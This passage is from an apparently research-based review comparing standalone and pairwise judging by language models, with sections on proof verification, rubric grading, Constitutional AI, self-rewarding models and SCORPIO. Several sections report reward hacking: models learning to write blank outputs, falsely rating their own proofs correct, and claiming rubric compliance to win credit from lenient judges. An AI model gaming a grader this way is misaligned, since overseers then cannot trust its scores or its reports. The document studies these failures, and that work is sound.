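| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1 |

The generator receives no reward if it rates a worthless proof as correct, and 0.24 if it reports that the proof failed. The reward is highest when it writes a correct proof and rates it as correct, which gives it an incentive to find and fix errors before it finishes. The prompt also includes a warning: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

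The model could learn to write bad proofs because they are easy to assess, much as a model in Singh and colleagues' training learned to write blank code. The reward weights prevent this. A blank proof with a self-score of 0 earns 0.24. Suppose a real attempt has a probability $p$ of being correct and is otherwise worthless. Even if the model gives it a self-score of 0, the expected reward is $0.76p + 0.24(1-p)$, or $0.24 + 0.52p$, so a real attempt never earns less on average than a blank proof.

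However, the reward sets a low threshold for a self-score of 1. If a proof has probability $p$ of being correct, the self-assessment earns an average of $0.24p$ when the generator rates the proof correct and $0.24(1-p)$ when it rates the proof incorrect. Rating it correct therefore gives a higher average reward whenever the proof is more likely right than wrong. A developer who wants more certainty than that needs further checks.

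Meta-verification does little to stop false claims of success. The meta-verifier is told to check the errors a report lists, so a report that lists none can get full marks even if the proof is obviously wrong. The penalty for a false claim comes from $R_{\text{score}}$, which depends on the verifier's score, so if the verifier misses an error, a generator that also misses it gets the full reward.

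The main limit on what DeepSeekMath-V2 shows about self-evaluation is that its generator learned to assess itself accurately because a separate verifier, trained on expert labels, was checking it. An ordinary model grading its own essay has had no such training, and experts agree less about essays than about proofs.

In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with a program that collected many verifier reports on each proof and used meta-verification to check the reported errors. A proof got a low score if enough confirmed reports supported that score, and a 1 if meta-verification confirmed none of the reported errors. They say these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every report misses a proof's errors, the program labels the proof "correct", and the next verifier is trained on that label.

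### Choosing and improving proofs with standalone scores

Shao and colleagues tested the self-scores on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model made 32 separate attempts at each problem, and in each attempt it could revise its proof up to seven times, stopping early if it gave itself full marks. For each problem, they picked the proof with the highest self-score, and these proofs were significantly better than the average attempt. Ties must have been common, since there are only three possible scores, so self-scores can sometimes help with selection even when they are saturated. But the final version of the verifier graded the proofs, so some may have received higher grades because they suited that verifier.

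The competition results are stronger evidence, because mathematicians graded them. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. Each check gave one of three scores, so averaging them produced a much finer scale. The program kept the 64 proofs with the highest averages and paired each with eight of the reports from its checks, favouring reports that had found errors. The model then wrote a revised proof from each pair. This process repeated for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

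One model wrote and checked all the proofs. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks. On the others, it usually found real errors in its own proofs, so a user could have known not to trust them.

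This checking took a lot of computation, with 4,096 checks per problem in the first round. Comparing every pair of the 64 proofs once would take 2,016 comparisons, but each involves reading two proofs, so the total amount of reading would be about the same. Shao and colleagues didn't test that alternative. Their results show that standalone judging can work very well with enough training and computation, but they don't show that it beats comparison when both use the same amount of computation.

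Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used a similar search with Nvidia's Nemotron models and earned a gold-medal score at the 2026 IMO. They used most of DeepSeek's reward but set the weight on self-assessment to zero and left the checking to separate calls. They didn't compare training with and without the self-assessment reward, so its value remains uncertain, but their result shows that a generator can do without it if other calls check its work.

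### Requiring every check to pass

A proof with one fatal error is wrong even if most reviewers miss it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, therefore check a proof several times and reject it if any check finds a flaw. Suppose each check independently has a 20% chance of noticing an error. At least one of eight checks will notice it 83% of the time. A majority vote would reject the proof only about 1% of the time, because at least five checks would have to notice the error. In the paper's experiments, majority voting barely improved on a single check.

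But false alarms also add up. If each check wrongly faults a good proof 2% of the time, eight checks will reject 15% of good proofs. At 5% per check, they will reject about a third.

How much this matters depends on how many of the alarms are false. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected under a version of this rule, although human graders had marked them correct. Nine had critical errors that the graders had missed, nine had minor errors, and the objections to the other two were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much weaker model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. So the rule suits a judge that rarely invents errors, which is what meta-verification tries to produce.

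Kong and colleagues use the same rule in their benchmark, counting a proof as correct only if it passes all eight checks by their trained verifier. On the 94 held-out proofs, the rule raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. The gain is worth the loss, though about one invalid proof in seven still passed.

Moshkov and colleagues had two models check each proof eight times, and ended the search for a problem only if all 16 checks gave full marks. They later tried looser rules on 300 proofs, using a jury of three other companies' models to decide which were correct:

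| Full marks needed | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 checks | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 checks | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 checks | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The sample deliberately included many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so these rates are useful for comparing the rules but don't describe typical proofs. Rejecting four out of five correct proofs mostly just slows the system down, because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the models can revise it, and the system can still submit it if nothing better turns up. Accepting an incorrect proof, however, ends the search permanently. A company that paid for each attempt, or a user waiting for an answer, might prefer a looser rule.

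The strict, all-or-nothing rule worked at the competition. The search accepted proofs for four of the six problems, and all four got full marks. On the other two, the search ran until time was up, and the system submitted its highest-scoring drafts, which got one point out of seven each. The average scores were less reliable. Their sum over the six problems was about 32 points, two more than the official total, and the whole excess came from the two failed problems.

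Repeated checks can't catch an error that the judges always miss. In a separate test on 30 problems, the strict rule accepted 25 proofs. The jury gave 23 of them full marks and took one point off another for a formality, but it gave the last one zero because it relied on a false symmetry and a counterexample disproved its conclusion. That proof had passed all 16 checks, and it also passed eight more by a third model. Using judges with different weaknesses helps somewhat. One of the two models would have accepted eight incorrect proofs by itself, but the other model's checks rejected six of them.

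### Scoring one output against a rubric

Most tasks have no equivalent of a valid proof, so developers write a rubric instead. *Autorubric*, by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), is an open-source tool for scoring single outputs this way. It sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so that a good impression on one criterion doesn't affect the others. For a yes-or-no criterion, the judge says whether the output meets it, or that there isn't enough information to tell, and gives a reason. The tool adds up the weights of the criteria the output meets and divides by the total available. If the criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and an output meets the first and third, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. A rubric can also include faults with negative weights, which lower the score.

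A developer can use the separate verdicts to see what to fix, but they are sometimes wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch used Gemini 3 Flash to grade students' chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria. The model agreed with human graders on 78.0% of decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. On a set of chatbot conversations, it matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. For qualities on a graded scale, such as helpfulness, it matched the label exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one step. Its overall scores were also too high on average.

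Supporters of standalone judging say that a written standard gives scores a fixed meaning. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, tested this by giving four leading models a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme, and asking them to grade 224 high-school students' answers to 14 mathematics problems. No model gave the same mark as the expert more than 38% of the time. Depending on the model, between 26% and 49% of the marks were wrong by at least two points. The marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply, since a second human grader gave the same mark as the expert on 82% of a sample of 50 answers and was never two points off.

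The models did better on other models' solutions to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro's exact agreement rose from 37.7% to 67.6%, and its errors of two points or more fell from 28.7% to 12.8%. Asking it to verify the work before scoring didn't help with the students' answers, and neither did rewriting them in a tidier style. Mao and colleagues suggest that students make more varied and surprising mistakes than models do.

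The results on model-written solutions are more relevant to self-evaluation and less discouraging. Even so, a rubric and a reference solution didn't guarantee accurate marks. In many of its worst errors on students' work, Gemini was too lenient, such as when it gave credit for steps that followed a calculation error or overlooked a gap in the logic. The study doesn't test comparison, which might have had the same trouble with unfamiliar reasoning.

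A better rubric can reduce leniency. Quinn and colleagues used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the judge. They started with a general rubric, showed the model some attempts it had misjudged along with the true outcomes, and had it rewrite the rubric. One new criterion was whether the agent had fulfilled the request. Out of 52 failed attempts at customer-service tasks, the judge passed nine with the old rubric and six with the new one. This is a reduction of a third, not about half as they report, and a difference of three attempts could easily be chance. With either rubric, the judge also rejected eight of the ten successful attempts. As with DeepSeek's verifier, the improvement depended on knowing the true outcomes of some examples.

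### What happens when models train on rubric scores

Leniency does more damage when the scores are used as a training reward, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Several studies from 2026 measured this over-crediting. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three models in a stronger panel. That share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

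The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit when a response met only one of a criterion's two requirements, when it only implied the required claim, or when it covered the right topic but didn't meet the criterion. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, made the same kinds of mistakes but about a seventh as many. The panel rejected only 15% to 28% of its new credits, with no upward trend.

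*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, in which a model's score from its training judge climbed to 72% on a medical test, while a stronger judge's score for the same responses peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't rely on the same shortcut every time. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions, but only from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The training judge still gave credit for many criteria that the stronger judge rejected.

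Two other studies found a failure much like the one Shao and colleagues saw in their first generator. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the required explanation was missing. At one late stage, a keyword search flagged such claims in 3,082 of 4,096 responses. The judge often accepted them, and for 41.2% of prompts it gave full marks to all eight responses. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high scores that a judge gives to empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is absent.

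A stricter judge would solve only part of the problem, because a rubric can also leave things out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when the stronger judge was used in training, models grading with the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while models grading without it preferred the responses from before training. The trained responses covered more of the required points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A standalone judge can therefore apply every criterion in its rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer.

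## The case for giving each format a different job

Some training pipelines use both formats, each for a different task. Revising a draft requires feedback on its specific flaws, so it makes sense to judge the draft alone. When a pipeline trains a model on preferences, the judge has to consider two responses together, because the training data must show which one is better. Developers who divide the work this way don't have to decide which format is better overall, but they often need to convert judgments from one format to the other, and several methods do this.

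In the best-known example, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic chatbot to handle harmful requests without any human labels for harm. They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and had models apply it first to single responses and then to pairs.

### One request through Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues started with a chatbot that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it would go along with harmful requests. In their worked example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. A program then picks one of 16 principles at random, in this case an instruction to identify ways in which the chatbot's last response was harmful, unethical or illegal. The chatbot answers that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Given a matching instruction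 to rewrite its response, it advises against the hack and warns of legal trouble.

The chatbot went through four rounds of critique and revision for each of about 183,000 prompts, with a newly drawn principle each time. Bai and colleagues then trained a new model on the revised responses, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. In the critique stage, the chatbot always judges a single response of its own, within the conversation where it wrote that response. The critique identifies something the chatbot can change. Learning only that another response was better would help it much less with the revision.

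In the comparison stage, the newly trained model writes two responses to each prompt. Bai and colleagues give only a template for this stage, so suppose the wifi request produces these two:

- A: "I can't help with that."
- B: A refusal that explains the privacy problem and suggests asking the neighbour for the password.

A separate "feedback model" reads the conversation, both responses and a principle from a second list of 16. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The program takes the probabilities that the model gives to A and B, the letters for the two responses, and rescales them to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, for example, become 0.25 and 0.75, which are the label for the pair. A critic looking for harm would find little wrong with either response, but the comparison can still favour the more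 useful one.

Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on about 183,000 of these labels, along with 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. They then used its scores for single responses as the reward in reinforcement learning. So the pipeline starts with standalone critiques, moves to comparisons and ends with standalone scores.

Human raters who chatted with the models found the final one less harmful than both the model from the critique stage and models trained on human labels for harm. This is good evidence for the pipeline as a whole, but it doesn't show that comparison caused the improvement, because the comparison stage also introduced a different judge, a new prompt and reinforcement learning.

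Comparison also had problems. With too much training, the model became harsh towards users and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A principle for choosing the less harmful response doesn't define when a response is harmless enough, which may have encouraged this. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory responses.

The researchers also had trouble with overconfident labels. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it usually committed to one response, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Training on these labels made the chatbot's responses more extreme, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. They judged both fixes mostly by reading samples.

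### What Anthropic's two tests measured

Before building the pipeline, Bai and colleagues checked whether a language model could replace human labellers. They used 438 pairs of responses in which one response was more helpful, honest or harmless than the other. Earlier work supplied 221 of the pairs, and the other 217 were new, harder and mostly about subtle harms. A preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels scored each response, and its judgment counted as correct if the better one scored higher. Language models without that training compared both responses and picked one. Writing out their reasoning helped the larger models considerably, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, would be competitive with the preference model.

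The result supports using AI labels but provides little evidence about format. The preference model scored responses one at a time and the language models compared them, but the two kinds of judge also had very different training. A test of format alone would need to have the same language model judge the pairs both ways.

The second test was a proper ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. The model either criticised its response and then revised it, or revised it straight away. A preference model then scored how harmless the revisions were. Critiques helped small models but made almost no difference for large ones.

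Bai and colleagues noticed that even the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision calls stealing unethical and illegal and suggests food banks, and the second is almost the same. Yet the third critique is that the response should mention that theft is illegal. The fourth is that talk of illegality is too intense for young children, though the user never mentioned any, and the final revision leaves it out. One of the 16 principles is about suitability for children, so the program had probably drawn that one for the fourth critique.

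This example shows a weakness of repeated standalone critique. The AI looks for something to fix in each round but doesn't check whether the new version is better than the last. Comparing each revision with the one before could have ended the process sooner. DeepSeek's meta-verification, described in the previous section, deals with the same problem by checking whether the reported faults are real.

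The ablation supports only part of the case for giving each format a different job. Large models could improve a single response without writing a critique first. In both conditions, the model saw one response at a time, so the test can't show whether a second response would have helped it find faults.

### Turning standalone scores into preferences

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built preferences from standalone scores. Their model, based on Llama 2 70B, wrote four responses to each prompt and scored each one alone from 0 to 5. Under the scoring prompt, a response earned points one at a time, starting with relevance and ending with expert quality. Scores varied between runs, so the researchers averaged three for each response. They then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

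For example, if the averages are 4.3, 4.0, 4.0 and 2.7, the first response becomes the winner and the last becomes the loser. The program discards the middle two, or the whole prompt if the highest and lowest scores are equal. The model then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes winning responses more likely relative to losing ones and doesn't need a separate preference model. The improved model writes and scores the next batch.

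In a test judged by GPT-4, a model given one round of this training beat its predecessor on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%. After another round, the new model beat its own predecessor on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The average length of responses more than doubled over the two rounds, and judges often prefer longer answers, so some of the gain may not reflect quality. The model didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning.

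Three of the experiments show what the conversion depends on. In the first, Yuan and colleagues trained the model to imitate 11,254 of its responses that had scored a perfect 5, instead of training it on pairs. The model didn't improve, winning 29% of comparisons with the starting model and losing 30%. Responses scored 5 may not have been very good. On a set of questions with human rankings, only 41.5% of the responses that the first version of the judge scored 5 were the ones people had ranked top. Picking at random would have found the top response about 35% of the time, since each question had just under three responses on average. The same judge's scores put two responses in the right order 78.7% of the time, which suggests that the scores were more useful for ranking responses than for identifying good ones. But the experiment also changed the training method and removed the losing responses,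 so it doesn't prove this.

The second experiment skipped the judge's training. The judge then gave mostly 4s, and because the program discards ties, only 541 usable pairs remained, compared with 3,964 for the trained judge. Converting scores into pairs can therefore fail when most of the scores are the same.

The third compared two scoring prompts, both with a five-point scale. An early version of the judge agreed with the human order on 65.1% of pairs with the prompt that adds up points, but on only 26.6% with the one that describes each score as a category. The wording of a standalone prompt can evidently matter a lot, at least for a model of that generation.

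The judge's own training also relied on comparison. Yuan and colleagues had human rankings but no human scores out of 5, so they had a model generate scores and kept those that put the responses in the same order as the rankings. Human comparisons thus helped train a judge that scores responses one at a time, and the researchers then used its scores to make new comparisons. They never had the model compare its responses directly, so their results don't show that scoring was the better way to make the pairs.

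Later projects changed parts of this method. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual reasoning steps and build preference pairs from them. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reuses the idea of checking scores against preferences. For one of its baselines, it keeps two standalone judgments as training examples only if the preferred response scored higher.

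*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a mathematical theory of self-rewarding in which the reward is the log probability that the model assigns to its own response. The model never checks the response against a list of criteria, so the theory's guarantees don't show whether such checks are sound.

### Using standalone scores directly

If a model can score responses one at a time, a developer may not need comparisons. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. In standard RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a preference model supplies the reward, as in Constitutional AI's comparison stage.

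In their direct version, the language model rates each response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, rather than the single number it prints. Kwok and colleagues later used the same method to avoid ties.

On a Reddit summarisation task, people preferred the direct version's summaries to the standard version's 60% of the time. The same small model, PaLM 2 XS, supplied the feedback for both versions. For helpful dialogue, the judge was an exact copy of the model as it was before training, so this was self-evaluation in a fairly strict sense. People preferred the trained model's responses to the original's 66% of the time.

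The direct version did better in the summary test, but it both scored responses one at a time and removed the preference model, so the gain may not come from standalone scoring. A preference model can misrepresent the judge's preferences. It can also become outdated, because it learns from responses written before training and then has to score quite different ones. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to avoiding these two problems. A fairer test of format would have the judge compare fresh responses during training, or train a preference model on standalone scores.

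The small judge may also have been especially bad at comparing responses. Its choices matched people's on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2 model, and the order of the responses affected smaller models more. Lee and colleagues averaged the verdicts from both orders to reduce that effect, but averaging doesn't help when neither verdict reflects which response is better.

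They also used both formats for their human raters. People ranked responses against each other for summarization and helpfulness, but rated each response separately as harmless or harmful when the task was to avoid harm. Raters can prefer one of two good summaries, but many responses were equally safe, which made them difficult to rank.

These experiments are several years old and used much weaker models than today's, but both approaches remain in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a review from April 2026, describes pairwise preferences and single scores as alternative forms of AI feedback. According to the review, a biased or overconfident judge can distort what the model learns with either form. The rubric rewards in the previous section are essentially direct scoring with more detailed instructions.

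### Kimi K2 uses standalone checks and comparisons

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a more recent pipeline that divides the work by whether a task has a checkable result. To collect examples of an agent using tools, the pipeline has a judge check each attempt against the task's rubric and keeps only the attempts that succeed. For prompts with precise instructions, code checks requirements such as length, and a language model checks those that need interpretation. Another check looks for responses that falsely claim to have followed the instructions. These are all standalone checks, because each attempt either meets the requirements or doesn't.

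Creative writing and open-ended questions have no such pass mark, so Kimi K2 judges its own responses by comparing them in pairs. Acting as a critic, it ranks them using several kinds of rubric. The core rubrics cover clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone, and human annotators add others for particular kinds of task. Two further rules forbid a response from opening with praise for the user or explaining why it is good. The second rule should discourage claims that a response satisfies the rubric, which fooled judges in *OPD Before RL*.

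During training, Kimi K2 also answers problems with checkable results, and these results update the critic. The updates are meant to keep the critic's judgment current as the responses change, avoiding the outdated preference models that concerned Lee and colleagues. The report argues that learning from checkable tasks also improves the critic's judgment of subjective ones.

Comparisons can't show whether a whole group of responses is good or bad, but that matters less here because the program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Training therefore depends on how the responses differ, and it can make the better ones more likely even if all of them are poor.

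*Kimi K2* credits this system with improvements in areas such as creative writing and understanding what users want. However, it doesn't compare the pairwise critic with one that scores responses one at a time, or test separately whether learning from mathematics and code improves judgments about writing. The paper acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident responses, because they discourage hedging and reward a single clear answer.

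### Turning comparisons into a rubric

Stricter grading doesn't help when a rubric leaves out something important. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use comparisons to find the missing criteria. Suppose a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention this. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, although the first is more useful.

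Their method uses comparison to extend the rubric and standalone evaluation to apply it. A language model reads one response from the model in training and one from an earlier version, lists the differences that matter, and turns any that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria with weights. Repeating this for eight pairs per prompt and merging duplicates leaves about eight new criteria. A second language model then grades each response alone against the longer rubric.

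Rezaei and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way and also tested drawing the new criteria from single responses instead. The pairwise figures below come from comparing the model's responses with those of its most recent earlier version.

| Test | Human-written rubric only | Criteria added from single responses | Criteria added from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 46.4% | 48.1% | 55.0% |
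| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 28.0% | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.4% | 51.1% | 56.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 36.2% | 33.6% | 38.1% |
| Expert questions, win rate | 51.8% | 57.1% | 56.5% |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test general chatbot responses, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions. Criteria drawn from pairs of responses did better than criteria drawn from single responses in most cases, but the largest lead, 6.9 points on AlpacaEval, falls to 1.0 after adjusting for length. On GPQA-Diamond, criteria from pairs did slightly worse in this version, although they reached 61.0% when the second response came from the model before training.

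This ablation of the format is not clean, because the single responses all came from the original model, while every pair included a response from the model in training. Bad habits the model picked up during training could therefore appear only in the pairs. A better control would extract criteria from the latest responses of the model in training, one at a time. Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the possible error in each training step shrinks as the total weight of the missing criteria shrinks, but this holds wherever the new criteria come from.

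OpenAI models wrote the criteria and did the grading, so the method isn't self-evaluation. A model could use the same procedure on its own drafts, but it might miss faults that all the drafts share.

### Training a standalone judge on pairs

Comparisons can also help train a judge that will later assess outputs one at a time. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common problem with training data. If a safe response and an unsafe one answer different questions, they differ in many ways, so the judge can't easily tell which difference explains the labels.

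They therefore have a language model rewrite each labelled response so that it should get the opposite label, while keeping the topic, style and length the same. A second model compares the two responses in both orders, and the program keeps the pair only if both verdicts match the intended labels. They train the judge, Qwen3-8B, on the original standalone examples and these pairs. In use, it is given only one response at a time.

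They tested judges on six yes-or-no criteria, including safety, hallucination and correctness. The numbers below are average macro-F1 scores, which measure accuracy with equal weight on the "yes" and "no" labels. Each judge worked alone in this test.

| How the judge was trained | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Separate standalone and pairwise judges, merged | 86.6 |
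| Standalone examples only | 87.9 |
| Standalone examples and pairs together | 90.4 |

Training on pairs alone barely helped. Learning which of two responses meets a criterion apparently didn't teach the judge to decide whether a single response meets it. Adding pairs to standalone examples raised the average by 2.5 points, with the largest gain on hallucination, from 94.9 to 99.6. The gain on safety was small enough to be noise.

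An earlier project, Prometheus 2, had found that merging two separately trained judges worked better than training one judge on both formats. Zangooei and colleagues explain the difference by considering how each method sets the model's internal parameters. Take a single parameter whose best value is $a$ for standalone judging and $b$ for comparison. Merging simply averages the two values. Joint training, with a share $w$ of standalone examples, gives approximately

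$$\theta = \frac{w h_a a + (1-w) h_b b}{w h_a + (1-w) h_b},$$

where $h_a$ and $h_b$ measure how quickly each kind of judging gets worse as the parameter moves away from its best value. Suppose $a$ is 0, $b$ is 1, and the two kinds of example are equally common. If standalone judging is nine times as sensitive to this parameter, joint training sets it to 0.1, close to the best value for standalone judging. Merging with equal weights sets it to 0.5.

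Merging works better than joint training when the two judges learn from unrelated data, as in Prometheus 2, because they make different mistakes and averaging cancels some of them out. When the pairs come from the same examples as the standalone data, averaging cancels fewer mistakes, and joint training can keep what helps. The results fit this explanation, though the theory relies on a simplified picture of training.

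The ablation shows that adding the pairs helped, but not how much of the gain came from comparison, because the pairs also gave the judge thousands of new responses to learn from. Training on those responses as standalone examples, with the labels reversed, might have produced some of the same gain, but the table includes no judge trained that way.

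## Accuracy and calibration under each format

Ranking and calibration need separate tests, because a judge can put outputs in the right order and still give misleading scores. Suppose it gives every correct proof a 3 out of 10 and every wrong one a 2. The order is perfect, but a user who takes a 3 to mean "probably wrong" will throw away good proofs. If a judge instead gives every proof a 70% chance of being correct, and 70% of them are, its calibration is excellent, but its scores can't help anyone choose between two proofs.

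### Counting the pairs a judge gets wrong

Buvanesh and colleagues ran the most useful test of ranking, because they had models judge their own solutions alone, in pairs and in groups, and compared the formats using equal compute. To measure ranking error on a problem, they pair every correct solution with every incorrect one and calculate the share of pairs in which the incorrect solution scores at least as high. For example, two correct and three incorrect solutions make six pairs. If the judge scores the incorrect solution higher in one pair and ties another, the ranking error is 2/6, or 33%. Counting a tie as a full error is strict, since breaking ties at random would get half of them right on average.

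Scores vary between runs, so a judge may rank a pair correctly on one run and misrank it on the next. For an incorrect candidate $i$ and a correct candidate $j$, let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge misranks them and 0 otherwise, and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that $Z_{ij} = 1$. The expected ranking error is the average of $p_{ij}$ over all such pairs.

This error splits into two parts. Dropping the subscripts, the mean of $Z$ is $p$. Because $Z$ is always 0 or 1, $Z^2$ equals $Z$, so the mean of $Z^2$ is also $p$. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, which here is $p - p^2$, or $p(1-p)$. Rearranging gives

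$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The ideal value of $Z$ is 0 and its average is $p$, so $p^2$ is the squared bias. The variance measures how much the verdict changes from run to run.

Splitting the error into squared bias and variance adds no information beyond $p$ for a single pair, but it is useful when averaged over many pairs. A ranking error of 30% could come from a judge that has a 30% chance of misranking each pair, which gives a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21. It could also come from a judge that always misranks the same 30% of pairs and always ranks the rest correctly, which gives a squared bias of 0.30 and no variance. Asking again helps only in the first case, because the second judge would repeat the same mistakes.

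### What averaging repairs and what it entrenches

The usual way to spend more computation on judging is to score each candidate several times and average the scores. Averaging reduces noise but doesn't change the average gap between two candidates, so it favors whichever one the judge scores higher on average. More scores therefore usually make the correct ranking more likely if the judge misranks a pair 30% of the time, but less likely if it misranks the pair 60% of the time.

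The table shows this calculation for one pair of each kind, assuming the gap between the two scores follows a bell curve. The last three columns are averages over the two pairs.

| Judgments averaged | First pair misranked | Second pair misranked | Ranking error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 45% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 15% | 69% | 42% | 25% | 17% |
| 16 | 2% | 84% | 43% | 36% | 7% |
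| 64 | under 0.1% | 98% | 49% | 48% | 1% |

Averaging can make a judge far more consistent but slightly less accurate. Real results are better, because judges get most pairs right more often than not. In Buvanesh and colleagues' experiments, squared bias fell at first, as averaging corrected those pairs, and then levelled off.

Ties are an exception to the 60% rule. Suppose a correct solution always scores 10, and a wrong one scores 10 on 60% of runs and 4 on the rest. If each is scored once, they tie 60% of the time, and a tie counts as an error. If each is scored four times, the correct solution has the higher average unless the wrong one gets four 10s, which happens 13% of the time. Averaging repeated scores can therefore separate solutions that often tie at the top of the scale, provided that the judge sometimes gives the wrong one a lower score.

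### A wrong answer that scored 9.95 alone

On some problems, the judge almost never notices a wrong answer. One test problem, from the February 2025 HMMT contest, asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy three equations. The numbers 4, 8 and 18 work, and their product is 576. But 1/4, 1/8 and 1/18 also work, because the equations depend only on the products of pairs of the numbers' logarithms, and reversing the sign of all three logarithms leaves those products unchanged. The answer is therefore 1/576.

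GPT-OSS-20B wrote 128 solutions to a math problem. Forty-five gave the correct answer, 1/576, but 67 gave 576, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer. Buvanesh and colleagues took one solution that got 576 by assuming that all three numbers were greater than 1, and had the model score it 20 times alone and 20 times in random groups of four. It got a 10 on 19 of the 20 runs alone, averaging 9.95, but a 1 or a 2 on 17 of the 20 runs in groups, averaging 2.60.

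In one of those groups, three solutions had the answer 576 and one had 1/576. The model compared the final answers, checked whether the numbers had to be greater than 1, and confirmed that the smaller ones satisfied the equations. It then gave the three wrong solutions a 1 and the right one a 10, so it wasn't simply choosing the most common answer.

Hsee's work on joint evaluation would predict this benefit, since a rival answer makes a hidden assumption visible. About 86% of random groups containing this solution would include at least one solution with a different answer, which is close to the 17 runs in 20 (85%) on which it scored 1 or 2. The same reasoning suggests that if all four solutions share a mistake, comparing them may be no better than judging them one at a time.

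### How SCORPIO uses random groups

Buvanesh and colleagues call their method of scoring shuffled groups SCORPIO, short for "Scoring Candidates Over Random Partitions". With 128 candidates, the model rates them in 32 random groups of four each round. After the last round, the program submits the candidate with the highest average rating.

Shuffling means each candidate is compared with different ones in each round, so being grouped with unusually weak or strong solutions matters less. The program doesn't need to track wins or choose which candidates to compare.

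Tests compared SCORPIO with standalone scoring and V1's tournament, using Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT mathematics, LiveCodeBench-v6 programming problems and a set of puzzles. The standalone scores were averages of repeated judgments, and all methods had the same maximum budget in dollars. Singh and colleagues' tests lacked this comparison because they never had a standalone judge score the same solutions several times.

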